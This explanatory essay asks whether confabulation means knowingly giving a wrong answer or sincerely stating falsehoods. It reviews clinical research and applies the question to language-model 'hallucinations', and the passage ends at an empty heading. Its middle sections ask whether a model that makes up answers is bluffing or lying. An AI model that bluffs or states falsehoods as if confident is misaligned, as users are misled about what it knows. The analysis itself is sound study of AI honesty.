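# Does confabulation mean knowing the right answer and giving another, or saying something false without knowing it?

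## What do the two definitions of confabulation say?

In neurology and psychiatry, confabulation means false memories, and false accounts based on them, that a person gives without meaning to deceive. Doctors see it after some strokes and head injuries, in dementia, and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. Psychologists and philosophers have extended the word to healthy people's sincere but wrong explanations of their own actions. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it for the false statements that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce in the same tone as true ones. "Hallucination" is the more common term for these statements.

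Some people, however, use the word to mean nearly the opposite. In the blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander (2026) argued that a model that says something false is guessing, as a pupil does in an exam. One commenter objected to calling this confabulation, which they wrote would require "knowing the correct answer and choosing to give a different one". By this definition, a model that doesn't know the answer and gives its best guess isn't confabulating. Another commenter replied that the standard definitions are the opposite, describing people who produce false memories, reports and explanations "without knowing that they are fallacious".

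A blog comment is not an authority on usage, and the objector conceded that psychiatry departs from the word's "general sense" by using it for stories that the speaker believes. That general sense is hard to find in a dictionary. Dictionary.com's entry *confabulation* gives two meanings: conversation, which goes back to the Latin root, and the filling of a memory gap with a falsehood that the person believes. Merriam-Webster's *confabulation* likewise describes a patient who is unaware that the memories are false. Neither entry includes knowingly giving a wrong answer in place of the right one.

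Most specialists take confabulation to mean saying something false without knowing it. Moscovitch (1989), a memory researcher, defined it as "honest lying". There is at least one exception, a 1986 description of confabulation as "an extreme form of lying or deception", which the Psychiatric Times article *Confabulation* lists among the inconsistent definitions in the literature. The view that a confabulator knows the right answer is a minority one, but it has an obvious appeal to anyone who has watched a chatbot give a wrong answer and, when asked again, the right one.

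### Two definitions, stated exactly

The objector holds the *known-answer definition*, that to confabulate is to know the correct answer and choose to give a different one. Under the *unaware definition*, to confabulate is to produce a false memory, report or explanation without knowing that it is false.

The known-answer definition sounds like a definition of lying, and its clearest cases are lies, but lying does not require knowing the right answer, and it does require intending to be believed. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), people lie when they tell someone else something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In the encyclopedia's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner thinks that his comrade is hiding with cousins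 and tells the guards that he is in the cemetery, where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner has lied, though he did not know the correct answer and gave it by accident. Someone who gives an absurd answer as an open joke knows the right answer and gives another, but is not lying, because they do not intend anyone to believe it. Taken literally, the known-answer definition would make the joker a confabulator, which is probably not what the reader intended.

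A person can be unaware that a statement is false without believing it. Dictionary.com's definition requires belief, while Merriam-Webster's requires only that the person be unaware of the falsehood. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines confabulation as statements or actions that are "unintentionally incongruous" with the person's history and situation. These definitions agree about a patient who is convinced of a false memory, but differ on someone who says "Tuesday, I think, but I'm not sure" when the answer is Wednesday. That speaker intends no deceit and does not know that the answer is false, but hardly believes it.

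Definitions also differ in scope. The dictionaries mention only memory. *What I make up when I wake up*, an article on dream reports, uses a wider definition that includes false explanations of one's own attitudes and behaviour, as long as the person gives them "sincerely and with conviction". The reply under Alexander's post also used the word in this wider sense.

### Five questions inside the word "know"

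Both definitions turn on what the speaker knows, and "know" covers several separate facts about a person. To compare the definitions at all, one has to ask:

1. Is the true answer stored?
2. Can the speaker reach it now?
3. Does the speaker believe what they say?
4. Does the speaker know that they lack the answer?
5. Did the speaker choose the false answer over the true one?

A person can have an answer stored in memory and still fail to give it when asked. *Confabulation*, by Moscovitch, describes a 61-year-old patient, HW, who had widespread frontal lobe damage after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. HW told his interviewer that he had been married for about four months, but his record put it at over 30 years. Asked whether he remembered his wedding well, he answered "No, not particularly", although in other interviews he could describe it in some detail. Some memory of the wedding was therefore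 a *stored answer*, meaning that it was present somewhere in his brain, even though he didn't produce it in reply to this question. An *accessible answer* is a stored answer that the speaker can produce under some fair way of asking. Moscovitch reports more generally that patients who confabulate often fail to answer questions that they could answer if they could devise a proper strategy for searching their memory.

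HW agreed that his account sounded a little strange, but when the interviewer asked whether he really believed that he had been married for four months, he said yes. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti treats the same answers from a patient called Henry as sincere reports of what he believes. How firmly patients hold such beliefs varies. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a trial report, describes "a great feeling of rightness" and strong resistance to correction in its definition, whereas Moscovitch has seen patients readily drop a story in deference to the examiner. The neurologist Armin Schnider told the magazine Brain & Life that confabulation is unintentional and "in many cases" not consciously perceived, which allows that some patients may suspect something is wrong.

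Knowing that one lacks an answer differs from disbelieving the answer one gives. A person can have a gap in memory without noticing it. If they notice it, they can say "I don't know", which is *abstention*, or answer anyway.

The known-answer definition requires a person to choose a false answer over the true one, which they can do only if they have access to the true one. But a person with access to the true answer can also give a false one without choosing to. For example, people blurt out the wrong name for a friend whose name they know well.

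### Five people who say they were at work

Suppose five people spent all of yesterday in hospital beds. When someone asks each of them what they did yesterday, they all say they were at work.

The liar is on the phone to his employer, from whom he is hiding his illness. The confabulator has amnesia. Dalla Barba and La Corte find that in most confabulations the patient mistakes a habit for a particular event, and going to work as usual is a typical example. The guesser was sedated all day, remembers nothing and says so: "No idea. At work, I suppose, before they brought me in." The bluffer also remembers nothing but does not want to seem confused, and tells a visitor, "At work. Busy day." The last person misspeaks: "At work. No, sorry, that was Monday. I was in here."

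| Speaker | Is the true answer stored? | Can they reach it now? | Do they believe what they say? | Do they know that they lack the answer? | Did they choose the false answer over the true one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Yes | Yes | No | They do not lack it | Yes |
| Amnesic patient | Uncertain | Not under this question | Yes | No | No |
| Guesser | No | No | Thinks it likely at most | Yes | No |
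| Bluffer | No | No | No | Yes | No, but chose it over "I don't know" |
| Misspeaker | Yes | Yes, a moment later | Not on hearing it | They do not lack it | No |

A listener could not tell the two speakers apart by their words alone, and real listeners make both kinds of mistake. The article in Psychiatric Times opens with a 73-year-old nursing-home resident whose aides called him "a liar and a troublemaker" for his stories about the staff. A stroke had damaged his memory, and the article presents the stories as confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe the opposite mistake. A patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too and sent him along. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

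Of the five speakers, only the liar fits the known-answer definition. The misspeaker knows the right answer but doesn't choose to give another, so evidence that a speaker knew the right answer all along cannot show that they confabulated in the objector's sense. The patient clearly fits the unaware definition. On its loosest reading, that definition also includes the guesser, who doesn't know that "at work" is false, and the misspeaker, who for a second doesn't know it either. To exclude them, the definition must require that the speaker believe the answer for longer than a slip of the tongue lasts.

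A bluffer is hard to classify because he knows that he does not know the answer, and neither definition covers that state explicitly. The known-answer definition excludes him because he has no correct answer to withhold. The unaware definition also excludes him if it requires him to believe what he says. If it requires only that he not know his answer is false, it includes him along with the amnesic patient, who is unaware that anything is missing.

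Alexander's post gives a good example of a bluff. A pupil who hasn't studied has to write an essay on the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, which Eli Whitney invented in the 1790s. The pupil writes that Thomas Edison invented it in 1910, that it made a cheaper kind of gin for drinking, and that a historian named John Smith wrote the seminal book on the subject. He doesn't know the true answer, so he makes one up rather than leave the page blank.

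A *guess* is an answer from a speaker who knows they don't know the answer, so a bluffer is also guessing. Unlike someone who guesses openly, the bluffer hides that he doesn't know. He therefore misleads the listener about what he knows, even if his answer about the cotton gin is right.

Whether a bluff is also a lie depends on how likely the bluffer thinks his answer is to be true. If he has no view about whether it is true, he does not believe it false, so he is not lying under the traditional definition. If he thinks it almost certainly false and wants the teacher to accept it, he is lying or very close to it. Alexander first called his post "Lies, Not Hallucinations" but says that friends talked him out of it by arguing that the model has no better answer to give. Having no better answer rules out confabulation on the known-answer definition, but it does not rule out lying, which requires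 only that the speaker believe the statement false and want the hearer to accept it.

### How a language model answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the question and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text. Because the pick can involve chance, the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

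The probabilities come from training. According to Alexander, a model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and predicts the next token in a text. When it gets the token wrong, the training process shifts the weights slightly towards a pattern that would have got it right. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often good. The developers then train the model further, partly so that it makes fewer false statements.

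The probability a model gives a token can differ from its confidence in a fact. After "I went out with my friend Mr.", a common surname such as Smith may be the best prediction, even though the text doesn't reveal the name. A model may also spread its probability over several words because the same true answer can be worded in several ways.

The model does many intermediate calculations between receiving the question and producing the probabilities, and researchers can record them. They can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on these recordings to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. They can use these methods to look for a stored answer that the model did not produce, or for a signal that it has no answer. The human concepts of belief and choice are harder to apply to a model. Picking a token from a set of probabilities does not by itself amount to choosing a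 falsehood over a truth, so evidence of such a choice would have to come from the calculations that set the probabilities.

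## What have clinicians meant by confabulation?

Clinicians described confabulation more than a century before anyone applied the word to a language model. In 1889 the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff reported that patients with severe memory loss, many of them alcoholics, gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. He called these accounts "pseudo-reminiscences". Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues write in *Confabulations (I)* (2011), a review of the concept, that the patients believed their accounts were correct. In 1900 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke defined confabulation as the emergence of memories of events that never took place. His definition doesn't mention belief or intention, but it excludes someone who remembers the truth and says something else, because that person has no false memory of the event.

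Wernicke and other German-speaking psychiatrists replaced Korsakoff's term with "confabulation", whose Latin root contains the word *fabula*, a story. "Confabulate" has an older sense, to converse, but people also use it loosely to mean making up a story. The loose sense covers both a child who breaks a vase and knowingly blames the cat, and a parent who makes up a bedtime story with no truth to hide. It therefore does not require knowing the right answer either.

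### Confabulation of embarrassment

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer divided confabulations into two kinds. In *confabulation of embarrassment*, a patient who cannot answer a question makes something up to cover the gap in memory. In *fantastic* confabulation, the patient tells an elaborate and often wildly implausible story that goes far beyond what is needed to cover a gap. A patient who has forgotten his lunch might say he had soup out of embarrassment, but embarrassment would hardly explain a claim that he dined with the Kaiser and then won a duel.

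Bonhoeffer's embarrassed patients provide some of the best support in the clinical literature for defining confabulation as knowing the right answer and giving another. They have a motive, they seem to have noticed that something is wrong, and making up an answer to save face looks like a choice.

Bonhoeffer's patient does not fit the known-answer definition, because he is embarrassed that he can't remember his lunch. At most he is bluffing to cover the gap in his memory. The definition does fit some people who save face, such as a man who remembers falling out of bed but tells the nurse that he slept well.

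Such patients may not be hiding anything. Schnider (2003) wrote that they answer "as if" trying to avoid embarrassment, and that in this early theory the desire to fill gaps was unconscious. An unconscious desire might lead a patient to produce an answer, but that is hard to call choosing a false answer over a true one. Not all patients fill gaps whenever they can, either. Schnider reports that confabulating patients were no more likely than others with amnesia to answer questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" But *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) describes a patient who confabulated unusually often when the expected answer to a question about personal events was "I don't know".

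Moscovitch objects that the wish to cover a gap cannot explain how a false story starts. HW, the patient who said that he had been married for four months, then said that he had four children, the eldest aged 32. He laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW said that he and his wife had adopted them. Moscovitch calls the claim about four months of marriage a *primary* confabulation, an honest answer to a question. The adoption story was a *secondary* confabulation, which HW probably produced to reconcile his first answer with his knowledge that he had grown-up children.

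Secondary confabulations are close to what Bonhoeffer meant, because they serve a purpose and the patient has sometimes noticed the problem they solve. But the patient need not know the right answer. HW could see that four months of marriage and four grown children did not go together without knowing which was wrong. The true length of his marriage, over 30 years, did not sound more reasonable to him.

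Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2020), in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, describe a 77-year-old woman who also defended her stories with new ones. Pictures of cities around the world prompted her to talk about journeys she had never made. When her doctors questioned her, she gave plausible explanations for the discrepancies and even for her lack of photographs.

### Talland and Berlyne

According to Lorente-Rovira and colleagues, the psychologist George Talland, who studied patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, defined confabulation in the 1960s as factually incorrect statements and narratives. His definition excluded deliberate falsehoods, random guesses, meaningless stories and most delusions.

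Talland rejected the embarrassment theory too, at least for the false statement that begins a story. He thought patients were simply trying to relate their experiences, not to please the listener or fill gaps. In one of his cases, which Moscovitch retells, a patient noticed a painting of the sea in the examiner's office and began telling a story about his life as a sailor.

Berlyne (1972), in *Confabulation*, complained that psychiatrists used the term widely and defined it poorly. His own definition, which Lorente-Rovira and colleagues quote, was a "falsification of memory" that occurs "in clear consciousness" together with amnesia from an organic cause, such as brain damage. Berlyne applied "falsification" to the memory and did not mention an intention to mislead, though the word can suggest fraud. His definition excludes delirious people, because they lack clear consciousness, and most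 liars, because they don't have amnesia. It does not expressly exclude an amnesic patient who lies about something he does remember, so Talland's definition is stricter on this point.

In another respect, Berlyne's definition is narrower than many clinicians now want. Moscovitch describes confabulation in people whose main problem is not memory. Some patients blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas insist that they can see, and describe in detail a person who is not in the room. Some patients with aphasia, a language disorder, define nonsense words. These patients need not have forgotten anything, but they too are unaware that what they say is false.

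### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Berlyne kept Bonhoeffer's division but changed the description. He called the brief kind *momentary*, and said it always came in reply to a question and drew on real memories that the patient had placed at the wrong time. In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman changed the names again, to *provoked* and *spontaneous* confabulation. These are the terms most used today, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023).

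Kopelman's terms imply less about the patient's mind than Bonhoeffer's did. Bonhoeffer's "embarrassment" is a motive, so a doctor who uses the term has to decide why the patient answered. A *provoked confabulation* is a false answer prompted by a direct question or a memory test, whatever the reason for it. A *spontaneous confabulation* is a false account that the patient gives without prompting.

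Provoked confabulations are common when clinicians give memory tests to patients with amnesia. Kopelman noticed that they resemble the errors healthy people make when they try to recall something after a long delay. Remembering is partly reconstruction, and when little of the original memory is left, people reconstruct more and get more wrong. In an example from the Psychiatric Times article, an examiner tells patients with Alzheimer's disease a story called "Goldilocks and the Four Bears" and asks them to repeat it. They often tell the version with three bears, which they know very well but which isn't the story they were asked to repeat.

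Berríos, a psychiatrist and historian of the concept, hypothesizes that confabulation is a disorder of a storytelling function that healthy people also have, to varying degrees. He complains that much of the existing theory is speculation based on a few anecdotal cases.

In experiments, researchers usually measure provoked confabulation by counting errors. Schnider and his colleagues counted the false words that patients produced when recalling a list. In a schizophrenia study described in the Psychiatric Times article, Nathaniel-James and Frith read six stories aloud and counted any information that people added when retelling them. These counts do not show whether people believed what they added, guessed it or made it up to please the examiner. They could also include lies, though few patients have a reason to lie about a list of words. Schnider also found that provoked confabulation was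 associated with relatively better recall of the correct words. Patients deliberately withholding right answers would presumably have recalled fewer.

Under the definition in StatPearls, a medical reference work, a patient who confabulates must believe what they say. StatPearls gives the example of a doctor who asks for the name of the 44th president of the United States and gets a wrong name instead of "I don't know". But the wrong name alone doesn't show that the patient believes it, since they could just as well be guessing.

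Spontaneous confabulations usually give better evidence of belief, because some patients act on them. Schnider and his colleagues used the term for patients who produced false accounts with no external trigger, seemed convinced of them and occasionally acted on them. One was a dentist in hospital after a weakened blood vessel burst in his brain. He repeatedly left because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. He would have had little reason to go if he had known that he was a patient himself.

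Another patient was sure that he was in Bordeaux when he was in Berne. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

Clinicians still disagree about whether provoked and spontaneous confabulation are separate disorders or mild and severe forms of the same one. Schnider later proposed four types instead of two: errors in memory tests, momentary confabulations in conversation, fantastic confabulations with no basis in reality, and "behaviorally spontaneous" confabulations, which patients act on. He thought only the last type had its own specific mechanism. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues found no evidence for this division.

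### "Honest lying"

Moscovitch (1989), in *Confabulation and the Frontal Systems*, used the phrase "honest lying", literally a contradiction, for statements that sound like lies to someone who knows the facts. In a later chapter, he explains that confabulators typically do not intend to deceive and are unaware that what they say is false. "Typically" leaves room for exceptions, but the definition requires more than Talland's, which excluded deliberate falsehoods without mentioning awareness.

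Asaf Gilboa and Moscovitch repeated the phrase in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Confabulation*, a chapter in the 2002 second edition of *The Handbook of Memory Disorders*. A commenter under Alexander's post cited the chapter, misdated to 2015, in reply to the known-answer definition. Gilboa and Moscovitch wrote that the patient gives information that is "patently false and sometimes self-contradictory without intending to lie", does not know that it is false, and sometimes clings to it when confronted with the truth. They also thought that confabulation was probably not a way of compensating for lost memory, contrary to Bonhoeffer's account of embarrassment.

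A patient can know that his memory is bad and still not know that something he says is false. Moscovitch thought that confabulating patients were usually unaware of both, but Belli and colleagues describe a man in his late fifties with Alzheimer's disease who knew that his memory was failing. He had complained of it himself, and a questionnaire on awareness of illness confirmed that he understood the problem. He was nevertheless certain that his sister was stealing from his house, and he told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could spend time with a lover.

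These claims could also be delusions, and Belli and colleagues considered that possibility. They decided on confabulation partly because the patient was worried rather than jealous or angry, and partly because his stories seemed to draw on real events. His sister regularly looked after the house and had probably moved things. If Belli and colleagues are right, a patient can know that his memory is unreliable without knowing which of his memories are false.

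The same man answered every question correctly on the Confabulation Battery, a 165-question test that the neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba designed to measure provoked confabulation. Dalla Barba's definition, which uses the phrase "unintentionally incongruous", covers actions as well as statements, so it includes patients like the dentist, who was confabulating when he walked out of the hospital even if he said nothing.

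This definition excludes lying more clearly than bluffing. The man who tells his employer that he is at work knows that his statement does not match his situation, and intends the mismatch. A bluffer who has forgotten yesterday and says "At work" knows that he is making the answer up, but he wants it to fit the facts, so any mismatch is unintentional. Taken literally, Dalla Barba's wording therefore includes him. Loterre, an online scientific terminology database, makes the distinction between confabulation and bluffing even less clear by quoting Dalla Barba's definition and adding that patients use confabulation to compensate for memory difficulties.

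### Lying, denial and near-miss answers

The Psychiatric Times article attributes the description of confabulation as "an extreme form of lying or deception" to a single paper, R. Joseph's *Confabulation and delusional denial* (1986), but quotes too little to show whether Joseph held this view or was reporting it. The paper's title suggests something other than ordinary lying, since people believe their delusions. Moscovitch cites the same paper for a link between confabulation and damage to the right frontal lobe. Even at face value, the description supports only part of the definition of confabulation as knowing the right answer and giving another, because someone can lie without knowing the truth.

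Patients who seem to be protecting themselves from bad news provide a better historical argument for hidden knowledge. In a 1975 study, Guido Gainotti found that people with dementia were two or three times more likely to confabulate if, before their dementia, they had tended to deny or explain away illness and had a need for prestige and for dominating others. Moscovitch accepts that some people with dementia may confabulate to protect themselves from devastating knowledge, but he doubts that this explains most confabulation after brain injury, because those patients are usually too indifferent to their condition to need protection from it.

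If a false story protects a patient from a fact, some part of the patient's mind has presumably registered that fact, so the true answer may be stored. But the story protects the patient only while they don't consciously recognise the fact. A woman who tells her doctor that her memory is fine because she cannot bear to think otherwise has not compared the two answers and chosen the false one.

Ganser syndrome is the clearest clinical example of people who seem to know the right answer and give another. The German psychiatrist Sigbert Ganser described it in 1898 in prisoners who gave wrong but nearly right answers to very simple questions. A patient might say that two and two make five, or that a horse has three legs. Such answers show that the patient has understood the question. A single near miss is weak evidence that the patient knows the right answer, because a confused person can also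 come close to it. But someone who misses by one on question after question, and is never right even by accident, probably has some access to the answers they are avoiding.

Ganser classed this as a hysterical twilight state, a clouding of consciousness with a psychological cause, rather than as confabulation. His patients also had hallucinations and lost feeling in parts of the body. Berlyne's definition would exclude them because their consciousness was not clear and the syndrome does not require an organic amnesia. Other psychiatrists suspected that the prisoners were faking. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual placed the syndrome among the factitious disorders, in which people deliberately feign or produce symptoms. Later editions moved it to the dissociative disorders, in which people lose normal conscious access to their memories or sense of identity. A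 patient who is faking fits the known-answer definition exactly, but one who is dissociating may have the right answer in memory without choosing to avoid it.

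## Do people who confabulate know the true answer?

Ganser's prisoners aroused suspicion because their wrong answers were so close to the right ones. Most confabulating patients give no such clue. Asking them whether they know the truth doesn't help much, since a liar and an honest patient would both say they had already told it. Researchers have had to look for hidden knowledge indirectly, by setting tasks that a patient can get wrong in several ways and seeing which mistakes the patient makes.

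### Memories from the wrong time

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes two patients who acted on false beliefs. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a weakened blood vessel burst in her brain, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both women's beliefs drew on their real occupations but were wrong about their present situations.

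Schnider and his colleagues designed a task to measure this kind of mistake. Participants watch a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and say whether they have already seen each picture in that series. The first run is easy because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. Participants then watch a second run of the same pictures and again pick out only the repeats within that run. Every picture now looks familiar. If a teapot from the first run appears for the first time in the second, the right answer is no, even if the participant remembers it.

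Healthy people find this task easy, even with only a minute between runs. Patients with amnesia who don't confabulate do as well in later runs as in the first. But patients who confuse past and present gave far more false "yes" answers in later runs, even with 30 to 60 minutes between runs. Patients who made more of these mistakes also got more questions wrong about the date, the place and their own situation. When patients recovered the ability to do the task, they stopped confabulating.

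The mistake depends on a real memory. A patient who had completely forgotten the first run would find the second no harder, because only the repeats within it would look familiar. These patients recognised the teapot but couldn't tell that it came from the earlier run. Someone who knew the right answers and chose to give wrong ones would have no obvious reason to make errors only on pictures from an earlier run. The task doesn't measure how firmly patients believe their answers, but the psychiatrist's attempts to get to work are good evidence of belief.

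Schnider thinks a healthy brain sorts out which thoughts concern the present before the person recognises what they are about. He bases this on electrical recordings from the scalps of healthy people doing a similar task. When a picture from the first run appeared for the first time in the second, the recordings differed from those for all other pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds. In the first run, where people can tell new pictures from repeated ones by familiarity alone, the recordings for new and repeated pictures differed later, at around 400 to 600 milliseconds.

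Schnider proposes that when a memory becomes active, the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets, signals if the memory does not concern the present. The person recognises the memory only after this, and stores it again labelled as current or not. He hypothesises that the signal is missing in confabulating patients, so a memory of an old working day feels like a duty for this morning. If he is right, the patient never gets the chance to compare a true account with a false one and pick the false one. However, the recordings came from healthy people.

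Schnider found some support for this idea in a task where patients with amnesia had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulating patients learned the rule as well as the others did, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target stopped appearing on the first. He compares this with an animal that keeps choosing something after it stops bringing a reward. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept looking for her patients even though she never found them.

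Healthy people sometimes make the same mistakes. In a very difficult version of the picture task, volunteers gave more false "yes" answers after taking l-DOPA, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. l-DOPA is unlikely to have given them a reason to lie.

When the filter fails, it does not erase memories. According to Schnider, how much patients can store depends on how far back in the brain the damage extends, and is unrelated to whether they confuse past and present. The psychiatrist may have kept some memory of retiring or of arriving on the ward, but it would have felt no more current to her than her memories of work.

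Dalla Barba and La Corte also think that confabulating patients mistake the time of their memories, but they explain it differently. A single event, such as yesterday's lunch, leaves a weak trace in the brain, while something done hundreds of times leaves a strong one. When a patient tries to remember yesterday and the weak trace is missing or can't be retrieved, the strong one comes to mind instead, and the patient experiences it as a memory of that day. They describe a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome whose doctor asked how her illness had begun. She said that she had had such a sore throat that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

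They also cite an experiment by Serra and colleagues in which participants studied some items once and others four times. Patients who confabulated, unlike other patients with amnesia, treated the repeated items as ones they had seen only once. This fits the idea that confabulators mistake habits for single events, but it doesn't show whether they still have a memory of the event the doctor asked about. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe the traces of such events as "abolished or inaccessible", and a patient would still have a stored answer only if the trace were inaccessible.

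The two theories also differ on how much of the brain's memory system must survive for a patient to confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering personal events. They conclude that people who lose the hippocampus completely on both sides have amnesia but don't confabulate. Schnider says that even very extensive damage there doesn't prevent confabulation. One study he relies on concerns a patient with brain inflammation, which Dalla Barba and La Corte say was only mild in the right hippocampus. Neither side thinks memory loss alone explains confabulation, since many people with amnesia don't confabulate.

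### When the right answer is "I don't know"

If patients confabulated to cover every gap in their memory, they should do it most on questions that nobody can answer. Dalla Barba's tests include such questions. In his 60-question interview, the examiner asks what the patient did on 13 March 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (there wasn't one), and what the invented word "adikapo" means. His longer Confabulation Battery has 11 sets of 15 questions, and in two of the sets the right answer is always "I don't know".

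Belli and colleagues gave the battery to the 77-year-old woman who described journeys she had never made. She confabulated on only five of the 165 questions, three about events in her own life and two about public affairs. She got all 30 of the "I don't know" questions right, so she could recognise that she had no answer to a particular question, even though a questionnaire showed that she was unaware of her memory problems.

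These results come from one patient with mild symptoms. Others can behave differently, as shown by the patient with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome who confabulated most when "I don't know" was the right answer. But even people who confabulate every day sometimes decline to answer. The trial report *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes 20 patients who all acted on false beliefs in daily life. Before treatment, they left more than a third of the items unanswered when researchers tested their memory of words, pictures and news they had just studied.

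These patients sometimes declined to answer, so they noticed some gaps in their knowledge, but they apparently missed others. Some of their false answers may also have been guesses, which the researchers counted as confabulations. This makes it hard to say whether confabulators in general know that they lack an answer.

A patient's wishes could still influence what fills a gap. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists explanations for confabulation, including a proposal by Fotopoulou and colleagues that patients' motives bias their recall towards the positive. They based the proposal on the pleasant content of many confabulations. Such a bias would not show that patients choose their false answers, because people often remember a childhood holiday as sunnier than it was without deciding to.

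### Failed search and failed checking

In Moscovitch's theory, the true answer is often in memory but the patient does not find it. If someone asks what street you live on, the name comes to mind at once, without a search. If they ask what you were doing when you heard you had got your first job, you may have to search for the answer, first working out the year and remembering where you were living.

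The memory that comes to mind may be the wrong one, so people also need to check it. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a version of the theory in which an early, unconscious process assesses whether a memory is relevant and gives it a "feeling of rightness". The person may later check it deliberately against other things they know. Confabulation can result if either process fails. HW, who could describe his wedding in some interviews but not others, is a good example of a failed search. His story about adopting his children looks like the result of a failed check.

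Another theory is that people who confabulate misjudge where a memory came from. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and feelings than memories of imagined ones, which contain more traces of the person's own reasoning. A person who imagines something vividly enough may therefore later mistake it for something that happened. They may or may not also remember what really happened.

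A person whose memory search fails still has the true answer stored, and the same may be true when a check fails. If confabulation comes from these failures, patients should be able to give more correct answers when someone helps them search and check. The treatment trial tested something close to this. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks. In each session they studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar or a sentence about the therapist's weekend, then tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist pointed out every mistake and showed them the original item as proof. She also told them to think before answering, and to give no answer rather than guess.

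Another ten patients waited three weeks without treatment. The researchers tested both groups before and after, without giving feedback. Both tests used the same material, none of which appeared in the nine treatment sessions. The table shows average scores. Correct answers and missing answers could each reach 72, but confabulations had no upper limit because a patient could give several for one item.

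| Group and time | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after three weeks | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The treated patients gave about 22 fewer confabulations and 21 more correct answers. If they had merely learned to keep quiet when unsure, they would have left more questions unanswered rather than answering more of them correctly. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment and improved by similar amounts.

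The patients may not have known the right answers during the first test. They studied the material again for the second test, after the therapist had taught them to pay closer attention, so they may have stored answers that they had missed the first time. Standard memory tests provide some evidence against this explanation. The patients still had serious difficulty learning and recalling a list of words, but they added far fewer words that weren't on it. The researchers concluded that the patients could still check their memories after the brain injury but hadn't been doing so.

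The patients' behaviour outside the tests makes it unlikely that they were lying, even though a liar might also improve if a therapist exposed every lie. Those who could walk tried to leave the hospital or go to work. Patients with paralysis on one side tried to get up to do the same or to do housework, and staff had to restrain them to prevent falls. People rarely risk a fall for a story they know to be false. After treatment, patients were also less certain of the few confabulations they still produced, whereas a liar would have had no such certainty to begin with.

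The trial has several weaknesses as a test of the treatment. The researchers didn't assign patients to the groups at random, the therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the waiting patients received no other therapy for comparison. Because the count of confabulations included guesses, it is unclear how much of the fall came from patients correcting false memories rather than guessing less. The researchers report that the benefits lasted more than 18 months, but they followed up only five patients, and only one at 18 months.

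### Traces of the truth in healthy brains

Healthy people also have false memories, and their brains sometimes respond differently to true and false items even when they give the same answer to both. Roberto Cabeza and colleagues (2001) studied this using lists of related words in *Can Medial Temporal Lobe Regions Distinguish True from False?*. Someone who hears "sugar", "honey" and "candy" will often claim later to have heard "sweet", which wasn't on the list. In brain scans, the hippocampus responded about equally to words people had heard and related words they only thought they had heard. The parahippocampal gyrus, a neighbouring region, responded more strongly to the words they had heard.

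In *A Sensory Signature That Distinguishes True from False Memories* (2004), Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter found a similar difference with abstract shapes. Brain regions that handle the early stages of vision were more active when people correctly recognised a shape than when they mistook a similar new shape for one they had seen. Regions that handle later stages responded about equally in both cases. Slotnick and Schacter suggested that people may not have conscious access to the early difference.

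Results like these show that the brain holds some information about which items are genuine, so the true answer is stored in a weak sense, but they don't show that the person knows it. A doctor with a pressure cuff can detect high blood pressure in a patient who sincerely says that nothing is wrong. The information is in the patient's arteries, but the patient may not know it until the doctor mentions it. Similarly, a researcher can compare scans of many correct and mistaken answers and find a difference that the people in the scanner cannot use.

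To show that the information was accessible, a researcher would have to find a fair way of asking that brought it out. For example, people might wrongly say they heard "sweet" when shown that word alone, but reliably choose "honey" when shown both words and asked which one they heard. Even then, the earlier mistake would have been a choice only if they could already tell the words apart and decided to give the wrong answer.

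The signal Schnider found in healthy people is more plausibly part of what they know, because they also answer correctly and with little effort. People in the false-memory studies have a signal that distinguishes true items from false ones, but their answers do not reflect it.

### People who know that they are inventing

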